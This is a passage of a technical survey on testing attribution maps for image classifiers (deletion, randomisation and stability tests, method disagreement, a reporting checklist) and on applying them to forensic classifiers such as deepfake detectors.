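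Averages over all the images ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and no method was consistently best. A Friedman test, which checks whether the methods keep a similar order across the networks, gave p = 0.57. There is therefore no evidence that any method is more faithful by this measure, but the test is too weak to show that the methods are equally good. Nishankar and colleagues cut the number of sets from the software's default of 100 to save time, and they suggest that other settings might give different results.

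The benchmark also used the faithfulness estimate, a related measure that hides 448 pixels at a time. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 and LIME 0.015, but on MaxViT-S Grad-CAM scored −0.093. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.055). The benchmark took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a superpixel that LIME had marked as evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. This may have lowered the scores of LIME and other signed methods.

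### Masked images the classifier never trained on

Deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation all run the classifier on masked images, so missingness bias can distort the tests as well as the maps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a drop in the classifier's score may reflect lost evidence or the unfamiliar look of the masked image.

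*Back to the Baseline* tested how much the choice of fill matters, using more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills. The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Insertion may therefore favor maps whose top-ranked pixels quickly make the picture look normal again when restored.

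The choice of fill can determine which method scores best, even for a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the classifier's output by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise. *Back to the Baseline* proves that, for such a classifier, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients achieve the best deletion score with a zero fill. With added noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best.

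Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Average over several fills.** *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This makes it harder for one convenient fill to decide the result, but all three can still produce unnatural images.
- **Fill from the surrounding pixels.** *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the fill from a test called ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. It also runs the test in both directions, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant.
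- **Inpaint the gap.** As with LIME-G, an inpainter can restore the evidence. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The inpainter replaces snow with snow, then replaces the dog with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky".
- **Build a fill for the network.** *Back to the Baseline* searches for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero. This fill removed information while keeping images closer to the training data than the standard fills did. It requires access to the network, and every network needs its own.

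Another proposal is to cancel some of the fill's effect by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, or by comparing the two removal orders. *Back to the Baseline* found that one such measure did not fully stabilise the rankings across a wider range of methods and fills.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If accuracy on the altered test images falls sharply, the pixels the map ranked highest carried useful information. Because the new network was trained on masked images, their unfamiliar look is no longer a likely cause of the fall.

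Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, including plain and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did better.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the original classifier. If the original detector relied on the mouth, a detector retrained without it might learn to use the eyes and remain accurate, even though the map correctly showed what the original used. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class to the new network. Passing ROAR therefore shows that a method finds information that is useful for the task and hard to replace. The test also takes a lot of computation, since testing three methods at five removal levels means training 15 networks. It is more suitable for comparing methods than for analysing one contested image.

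### Randomising the weights

A map should change if the classifier loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They recomputed the map at each stage and measured its similarity to the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

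Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test because their maps changed when the classifier's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the higher layers were randomised. An edge detector can produce similar maps without using a classifier. These results led many researchers to treat passing the randomisation test as a basic requirement for an explanation method.

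Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) objected to using the test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, they showed that uninformative, noisy maps can get high scores because random noise bears little resemblance to any other map. They also showed that a faithful map may change only partly. For example, randomising the last layer of a ResNet-50 leaves the 2,048 feature maps that feed into it unchanged. If many of them are active over a dog, a randomly weighted sum may still be bright there, and the new output does depend on those activations.

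Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages maps over slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage that noisy maps have. The other randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, so it doesn't need a similarity measure.

Current papers still use the randomisation test, but alongside other tests. In October 2026, Møller and colleagues reported that their method passes it, and they also gave results for insertion, deletion and sensitivity to small changes. The August 2026 benchmark does not include it. It is still a serious warning if a map hardly changes after the entire network is randomised. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

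### Stability under small changes

If a change to the image is too small to see and leaves the score the same, the map should usually stay much the same. Max-sensitivity tests this by making several slightly altered copies of an image and recording the largest change in the map. Nishankar and colleagues used three copies of each image. These are their ResNet-50 results, where lower values mean more stable maps.

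| Method | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.33 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.96 |
| LIME | 1.31 |

Methods that average or smooth their values tend to score well here. LIME's poor score may come partly from shifted superpixel boundaries or new random masks, so it doesn't show that the classifier's behaviour changed. Keeping the segmentation and masks the same across runs would separate these effects from changes in the classifier's behaviour.

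Averages can also hide rare failures. In a separate run of 100 images on ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, and the worst image scored 523. A method's average may not apply to a particular image, so an analyst with one contested image should test that image.

A map can be stable but useless, as a plain grey rectangle would be. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through a transformer, had the lowest score of any method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were almost uniform. A map should also sometimes change, because when an image is close to a decision boundary, a tiny alteration can make the classifier rely on different evidence. Comparing the classifier's scores for the original and altered images helps to identify such cases.

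### Localisation

Localisation tests compare a map with an area that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM passed on 98% of images, occlusion on 95%, LIME on 94% and RISE on 82%. These figures also need a control, because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually large and central. A random point landed in the box about 60% of the time.

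Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the map's total value, or "energy", that falls inside the object's exact outline. This share was 58% for both Grad-CAM and VarGrad, 46% for SmoothGrad and 44% for the plain gradient. It would be 18% for a random map, because the objects cover 18% of the picture on average. The benchmark doesn't include this figure for LIME, RISE or occlusion.

The controls can also change the conclusions drawn from other localisation tests. Agarwal and Nguyen drew boxes from each map and counted how often the boxes failed to match the marked object. LIME's boxes failed on 28% of images and occlusion's on 42%. A box around the entire photograph failed on just under 40%, so occlusion did slightly worse than this control.

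Good localisation doesn't establish that a map is faithful. A faithful map for the husky classifier would highlight the snow instead of the animal, so it would fail a localisation test. The same caution applies when radiologists mark the target area or when it comes from a record of where a face was edited.

Some benchmarks also report sparseness, which is how concentrated a map's values are. On the ResNet-50, LIME's maps were the sparsest and RISE's were the most diffuse. This partly reflects the size of the units each method uses, so neither result makes a map better or worse.

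### Rankings on other networks

A method that does well on one network may do badly on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each of their eight networks and compared every pair of rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the linear-attention EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM's pointing-game score was 98% on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the random control.

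Because the benchmark covers only eight networks, it can confirm only large differences between methods. Two methods' average ranks had to differ by more than 5.34 places out of 11 to be statistically different. SmoothGrad's lead over plain gradients in the pointing game exceeded that threshold, as did RISE's lead over LIME in stability. The results are not a basis for choosing between methods a place or two apart. They also can't be used to judge how well rankings transfer between convolutional networks, because only the ResNet-50 is purely convolutional.

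### Synthetic images with known causes

FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), comes closer to providing correct answers to check maps against. It consists of computer-generated birds whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. Because a program draws each image, researchers can remove one part and redraw the scene without leaving a grey patch or a hole. The resulting drop in the network's score is an estimate of how important that part was. They then add up the map's values over each part and compare the totals with these drops.

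This avoids most of the problems with fills, and it can show whether a method distinguishes the part a network used from the rest of the bird. But the measured importance comes from removing one part at a time, so it misses redundant evidence just as occlusion does. The test would give a lower score to a Shapley map that divides credit for such evidence between the beak and the tail. The networks were also trained on cartoon-like birds with clear parts, so a method could do well on this test and still miss faint compression traces on a real face.

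An analyst can build a similar test for any method that needs only the classifier's scores. As in the ShapBPT test, a simple formula replaces the classifier. If the formula returns the share of the mouth's pixels that are visible, LIME should credit only the mouth when it uses the same superpixels, masks and fill as in the real run. For gradient methods, the analyst can instead train a small network on images in which a planted mark determines the class. The analyst then has to remove the mark to check that the network uses it.

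### A minimum set of tests

The following tests are a reasonable minimum for one map of a contested image.

| Test | What to do | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Change the random seed, then double the number of samples or steps | The estimate has not converged, so the other tests would partly measure noise |
| Deletion and insertion | Compare the map's order with 20 random orders, using two fills | The ranking doesn't match what changes the score. If it fails with only one fill, the result depends on that fill |
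| Small changes | Add faint noise that leaves the score almost the same | Details that move are too unstable to report, although larger regions may still hold |
| Random weights | Randomise the network from the output back, and finally all of it | If the map hardly changes, it mostly shows the image and is not evidence of what the network learned |
| Known cause | Run the same settings on a formula or network that uses one known feature | The method or its settings can miss this kind of evidence |

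With 50 regions, the deletion and insertion test takes about 4,200 queries, because it runs 21 orders (the map's and 20 random ones) through 50 steps with two fills and in two directions. A random map would have about a 5% chance of beating all 20 random orders in a given test. The random orders should hide pieces of the same size and shape as the map's regions, so that mask edges affect both equally. A blob in the centre of the picture is a useful extra control, because that is where the subject is in many photographs.

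An analyst who can only query the classifier can't run the random-weights test, which requires changing the classifier's weights. Skipping the test matters less for LIME and Kernel SHAP, because they compute their values from the classifier's scores, but these methods depend more on the fill used to replace hidden parts of the image.

A map can correctly highlight areas outside the marked object, so localisation is not on the list. If a map passes the other tests but highlights the background, the analyst should next change the background and check whether the classifier's score changes.

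## Interpreting disagreement and reporting a map

Two maps of the same image can highlight different regions even when neither method has a bug. The methods may measure different things or use different settings, or the maps may contain sampling noise. The classifier may also use overlapping evidence from several regions, so that there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. An analyst has to find out which of these causes applies before reporting either map.

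### Measuring the disagreement

In *Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM*, Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk (2025) compared the three methods on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the CBIS-DDSM breast cancer images and a pre-trained VGG-16 classifying ImageNet photographs. They measured the correlation between the maps and the intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index) of the areas highlighted. The maps overlapped by less than half on average and were mostly close to independent. The figures differed considerably between the two classifiers.

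Two maps can highlight the same feature and still have an IoU below 0.5. Two highlighted areas of equal size have an IoU of 0.5 when they share two thirds of their area. Suppose LIME and Grad-CAM both mark the mouth with a square 64 pixels wide, but one square sits 16 pixels lower and 16 pixels further right, which is half a Grad-CAM cell each way. Their IoU is 0.39. IoU also depends on the threshold, which determines how much of the picture each map highlights. Two randomly placed sets of pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.11 if each covers a fifth of the picture and 0.33 if each covers half, so an IoU means little without the size of the highlighted areas.

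In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. Most looked at whether the top features, their signs and their order matched. All but one thought values from different methods could not be compared directly. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to LIME and Kernel SHAP maps of photographs classified by a ResNet-18.

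| Measure | What it compares | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top regions that appear in both maps | 0.95 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only regions with matching signs | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only regions with matching ranks | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only regions that match in both | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all the regions | 0.90 |
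| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of regions in the same order | 0.93 |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel on the same network, had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed more closely, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate. Both scored the same regions, taken from outlines people had drawn around objects, so their rankings could differ in only a few ways. The two gradient methods ranked about 50,000 pixels, and they also measure different things.

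Results on a table of criminal defendants' records point to the same explanation. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Only the second pair multiplies by the feature's value or its difference from a baseline. If a linear classifier gives a pixel a weight of 2 and the pixel is 0.1 darker than the baseline, its gradient is 2 and its integrated gradient is −0.2. Both signs are correct, because brightening the pixel would raise the score and its darkness has lowered it.

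Small values can distort these measures too. For the three-region face, LIME gave the background −0.002 and SHAP gave it 0, so the sign agreement over all three regions is two thirds. The analyst should set aside values too small to matter before comparing signs.

### Finding the cause

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating disagreement. The investigator checks the target score and the units, then the baselines and the rules for hiding features, and then each method's approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The steps below follow that order and add tests of the classifier itself.

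1. Confirm that both maps explain the same class on the same scale. Then add up the signed values of each map within the same regions, so that the comparison no longer depends on whether a method used pixels, cells or superpixels.
2. Write down the question that each method answers. Occlusion's 0.30 and SHAP's 0.45 for the mouth of the three-region face answer different questions, so an analyst can report both, and more samples would not bring them together.
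3. Match the settings, including the baseline, fill, layer and kernel width, and run both methods again. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline disagreed on the sign of most features, for the same model and input. They count this as a failure only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents one map as the only correct one.
4. Repeat each method with new random seeds and correlate the runs. If two LIME runs correlate at 0.6 and Grad-CAM returns the same map every time, noise alone would limit the correlation between LIME and Grad-CAM to about √(0.6 × 1), or 0.77. An observed value near that limit calls for more masks before anyone interprets the difference.
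5. Hide the region that only one map highlights, using two fills, and record the score. Then hide the region that only the other map highlights, and finally hide both together. If each region alone makes little difference but the two together lower the score sharply, the classifier has overlapping evidence.
6. If the conclusion is meant to reach beyond this one network, repeat the explanation on other networks that perform equally well.

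In the overlapping case, either region would have been enough for the prediction, so there is no single answer to which one the classifier used. The analyst should report the three scores from step 5 without deciding which region was responsible.

### Networks that predict equally well

Suppose a second detector scores a face 0.90 whenever the mouth is visible and 0.10 otherwise. Like the first detector, it returns 0.90 for the complete three-region face. Its Shapley values are 0.80 for the mouth and 0 for the eyes, compared with 0.45 and 0.35 for the first. All four values are exact, so the maps differ because the detectors differ, and a better explanation method would not make them agree.

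*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, published in April 2026, tested whether this happens in trained networks. It used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, or how natural they looked. The researchers froze six pretrained networks and trained a small set of final layers on each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per network, with different random starts and different splits of the images.

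The table gives each network's correlation with people's ratings, then the part of that correlation that ratings of image quality don't explain. The last two columns give the average correlation between maps from the ten versions of the same network.

| Network | Correlation with ratings | After removing quality | Grad-CAM maps | LIME maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
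| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Maps from different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM correlations between networks were low to moderate on average, and LIME correlations were mostly low. A third method, which hides squares of three sizes around every pixel, gave correlations near zero except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35. Agreement varied widely from image to image.

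VGG16 and EfficientNetB3 predicted the ratings about equally well, but VGG16 did so almost entirely by tracking image quality. Its Grad-CAM maps still correlated at 0.99 from one version to the next. A network can therefore produce stable maps while relying on something other than what its users assume.

Retraining changed only the final layers, so the stability within each network is probably higher than it would be for networks trained from scratch. The Grad-CAM maps also came from a questionable layer in three of the networks. In ResNet152 and Barlow Twins, it was the last convolution inside the final residual block, before the shortcut addition. In DenseNet161, it was a convolution that supplies only 48 of the 2,208 channels the final layers receive. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM maps, but the maps from LIME and the masking method also disagreed,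 and those methods don't use that layer.

LIME is also limited here because its linear models explained only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs. The study is good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can have different maps, but exactly how much the maps differ is uncertain.

The researchers also averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions. This average correlated with people's ratings at 0.73, better than any single network. The masking method could explain the averaged predictor directly, but took several hours per image. LIME's linear models fitted the averaged predictor fairly well, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, yet LIME's maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6.

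Other networks are irrelevant when an analyst is explaining one detector's decision. They become relevant if the analyst wants to claim that the mouth contains evidence of manipulation that any competent detector would find.

### The impossibility theorem

In SHAP and integrated gradients, a positive value for a pixel does not guarantee that brightening it would raise the score, and a value of zero does not guarantee that changing it would have no effect. People often make both inferences, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither holds in general.

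The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The class of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of reasonably large ReLU networks does. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the small range of changes the user is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition for most pixels in a photograph.

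Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attributions to choose between two possible local behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers under the first and the second behaviour. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both. No rule based on the attributions can improve on that trade-off.

To see why, suppose a classifier takes a single pixel with value x, where the actual value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Classifier A returns 0.5x. Classifier B returns 0.75x up to x = 0.8 and 1 − 0.5x after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual pixel, so any method that satisfies completeness must attribute 0.5 to the pixel in each case. But brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's, and the plain gradient captures this difference, with a value of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The general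 proof works the same way. It keeps any desired behaviour near the input and changes the function between there and the baseline to give the attribution any chosen value.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution values from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can't be used to infer the classifier's behaviour near the image. The values are still valid as ways of dividing up a score. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME or occlusion, which are not complete, although these can fail for other reasons. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once.

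The result is a worst case over a class of functions, so the methods might work better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. They took 20 test images and changed sampled pixels by up to a tenth of their range. They used SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME to predict whether raising a pixel's value would raise the score and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. Every method came close to random guessing on images, though the simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data.

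The image experiment is strong evidence against interpreting attributions one pixel at a time. It bears less directly on claims about regions, because one pixel rarely matters much, the SHAP software hid blocks of pixels while the test changed single pixels, and LIME used random pixel noise instead of hiding superpixels. However, the theorem extends to groups of features, so it applies to regions too.

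*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, but proves a positive result for attributions to groups. This supports using regions as units when neighbouring pixels act together, though the analyst still has to choose the groups.

### Testing the claim directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and querying the model. To find out whether a score depends on a pixel, an analyst can try random values for the pixel and watch for a change. If the score can change by at most L per unit of pixel value, n queries detect a change of size ε within a range δ with probability at least

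1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries give a probability of 0.92. The test never produces a false positive. But the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels.

Testing one specified change takes much less computation. For example, checking whether covering a watermark with grey lowers the score by more than 0.05 takes two queries, one for the original image and one for the altered image. The result holds only for that photograph, fill and detector, but it doesn't depend on any attribution method. A map is useful for choosing which changes to test.

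### Why agreement is not proof

Matching maps may share a limitation, such as a black baseline that hides dark features, a superpixel that merges the lips with the chin, or a rule that ignores redundant evidence. They can also come from the same calculation, as with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the last layer of a standard ResNet-50. In that case, they count as one piece of evidence.

Researchers can also train a model so that explainers agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much explainers disagree when they train a model. This may make the model easier to work with, but the agreement doesn't show that the explainers are right.

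A second map adds the most when its method treats missing information differently from the first. Agreement between Grad-CAM, which hides no part of the image, and LIME with inpainted superpixels would be more informative than agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP with the same grey fill. Hiding the agreed region and scoring the image again provides better evidence than agreement alone. Someone with a stake in the result can manipulate a map, so an independent analyst should reproduce any map that matters.

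### What people do with maps

The best-known study of how people interpret image explanations is in the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students answered questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

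| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and snow is the kind of cue that superpixels show well. But no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the maps helped people tell good classifiers from bad ones or simply made them more suspicious.

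*Grad-CAM* reports two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 workers saw maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and chose which one each map was explaining. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which is still only about 11 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Since every prediction was correct, the study doesn't show that maps help people catch errors. The workers may also have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner.

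*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* tested explanations of stomach images from a swallowed camera capsule. Each of three groups of 20 people saw explanations from one method, either LIME, SHAP or CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), which measures how much a feature could change the output and how favourable its current value is. CIU gave the best support for decisions, and its users found it easier to understand. The study aimed to increase health professionals' trust, but its participants had no medical background. With 20 people per group, two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 31 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

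Maps can also have no effect on people's decisions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* cites a 2023 experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people judged whether images were real or fake. Showing them CAM-based explanations from an AI system did not shift their decisions. This null result doesn't by itself show that the maps were unfaithful, because people may have ignored them or found nothing in them they could use.

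The opposite risk is overreliance. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. Their own study suggests that experienced users also rely on a method's reputation. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions made from tabular data about criminal defendants. When the explanations disagreed, participants often chose one because of the method's theory or publication date, or because it matched their intuition. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time.

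In the same study, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreement. That figure covers only the 14 participants who said they met disagreement in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but choosing the explanation that matches intuition is a poor way to find an unexpected cue such as snow.

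A better study would show separate groups different kinds of map, show one group no map, and ask everyone a question with a checkable answer, such as how accurate the classifier will be on new images. It would include wrong predictions and misleading maps, because otherwise a participant who accepts every map would look as capable as one who can tell reliable maps from misleading ones.

### Filling in the reporting checklist

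In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a proposed ten-item checklist that covers the question, the method and the evidence. It is not an agreed standard. The table shows the checklist filled in for the Shapley map of the three-region face, assuming the detector belongs to a vendor and accepts only image queries. The grey fill and the repeat measurements are invented, like the rest of the example.

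| Item | What to report | Entry for this map |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and target score | Vendor's detector, with version and query date; architecture and training data unknown. Probability of "manipulated" for one photograph: 0.90 |
| R2 | Units and display | Mouth, eyes and background, drawn by hand. Signed values, with no rescaling or threshold |
| R3 | Baseline | Mid-grey. A completely grey image scores 0.10 |
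| R4 | Rule for absence | Hidden regions turn grey, whatever else is visible |
| R5 | Path or sampling | All eight combinations of regions |
| R6 | Properties | Complete: 0.45 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.80. The values do not give the effect of hiding one region |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Exact for these regions and this fill. Ten submissions of the original returned the same score |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Not run, because the vendor does not release the weights or training data |
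| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Deletion score 0.40, against an average of 0.57 for all six orders. The mouth's value stayed between 0.43 and 0.46 on five copies with faint noise |
| R10 | Known failure modes | A grey patch may itself look like manipulation. The mouth and the eyes share 0.30 of the evidence |

The weak entries are as informative as the strong ones. The deletion score in R9 is the best possible, but there are only six possible orders, so a random ranking would achieve it one time in six. R8 is empty, and readers should know that. A second fill would strengthen R3, and covering the mouths of known genuine faces would show whether the first warning in R10 applies.

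The report should also include details that the checklist doesn't list explicitly, such as the software and its version, the raw values, how many maps the analyst made, and why the analyst chose this one. If another method gave a different result, the report should include that map too. A reader who sees only the map that supported the conclusion can't tell whether other maps contradicted it, which matters especially if the map may be used in court.

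A conclusion should claim only what was measured. "Covering the mouth with grey lowered the detector's score from 0.90 to 0.60" describes two queries that anyone with access to the detector can repeat. "The mouth accounts for 0.45 of the 0.80 rise" is correct if the report adds that this is a Shapley value computed over three regions with a grey fill. "Brightening the mouth would raise the score" requires a separate test, and "someone altered the mouth" requires evidence from outside the detector.

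## Explaining forensic image classifiers

Researchers have trained image classifiers to detect manipulated photographs, match a picture to the camera that took it, estimate a person's age or sex from an X-ray, and sort wounds by type. If such a classifier is used in a criminal case, a judge or jury may see its heatmap but be unable to test it. The evidence in the image also often lacks a clear outline. It can be a faint noise pattern spread over the whole picture, which most attribution maps show badly.

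### Which methods suit which task

A deepfake is an image or video in which AI has altered or replaced a person's face or body. Momin, Sufian and colleagues survey explainable deepfake detection and cover Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, saliency maps and Anchors, a relative of LIME that looks for a set of regions sufficient to keep the prediction the same. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) describes seven earlier studies. Four of them used methods from this list, with LIME and Grad-CAM appearing in two studies each and SHAP, relevance propagation and Anchors in one each. The other three relied on learned features, prototypes or a multimodal language model. Six of the seven judged their explanations by looking at a small set of examples, so a method's popularity in this field is weak evidence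 of its faithfulness.

Camera identification depends on a different kind of evidence. Manufacturing differences make some pixels of a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, and this leaves a noise pattern in every photograph the camera takes. The classical test needs no neural network. The examiner removes the content of photograph I with a denoising filter F, which leaves a residual

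W = I − F(I),

and estimates the camera's pattern K from many of its other photographs. The correlation between W and the product I·K measures the match.

Suppose the correlation between a photograph and a camera's noise pattern is 0.02. Over a million pixels, unrelated patterns give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so 0.02 is a very strong match. Within one 32 by 32 Grad-CAM cell, the standard deviation is 0.031, so the same correlation can't be distinguished from chance. A network that has learned this pattern can therefore depend on the entire photograph even though no single region matters much. In that case, the correlation and its error rate are more useful to a court than a heatmap, though a heatmap can still expose a shortcut, such as a date stamp that only one camera in the training set prints.

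In forensic medicine, the evidence usually does have a location in the image. Age estimation from a hand X-ray relies on growth plates and small bones, which are large enough for Grad-CAM to separate from a lettered marker at the edge of the film. The network normally outputs an age in years instead of a class score, so Shapley values add up to the difference in years between the estimate and the baseline. The estimate can be imprecise even when the map is centred on the growth plates. If a network returns 18.6 years and its errors have a standard deviation of one year, there is still about a 27% chance that the person is under 18, before other evidence is considered.

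Sex estimation from a skull or pelvis has two classes, so the difference between the two logits is a suitable target for the explanation. For wounds, superpixels can follow the edge of the injury, and hand-drawn regions can separate it from the ruler or colour chart beside it. Fine marks, such as the scratches on a shoe print, need a pixel-level method.

### The 2024 comparison on a deepfake detector

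In a 2024 study that ranked LIME above SOBOL in most comparisons, Tsigos and colleagues used an EfficientNetV2 convolutional network trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset. The dataset contains 1,000 genuine videos and 1,000 fakes of each of four kinds. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face, Face2Face transfers another person's expressions, and NeuralTextures changes the expression around the mouth. For each kind of fake, the researchers took ten frames from each of 127 test videos, giving 1,270 images.

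They gave LIME and SHAP 2,000 masks each and RISE 4,000. SOBOL's settings come to 2,112 queries. To score the maps, they divided each face into about 50 SLIC superpixels and averaged each map's values within them. An automated procedure then made small changes to the one, two or three highest-ranked superpixels to try to make the detector classify the face as genuine. More of these attempts should succeed when a method finds the most influential regions, so lower detection accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

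The table gives the detector's accuracy after changes to each method's top three regions.

| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.432 |
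| RISE | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |

LIME did best in eleven of the twelve combinations of fake type and number of regions. The exception was FaceSwap with three regions, where SHAP led by 0.016, or about 20 of 1,270 images. Ten frames of one video resemble each other, so a difference that small could easily be chance. LIME's advantage was also small when only one region was changed. On DeepFakes, accuracy was 0.735 after changing LIME's top region and 0.750 after changing SOBOL's.

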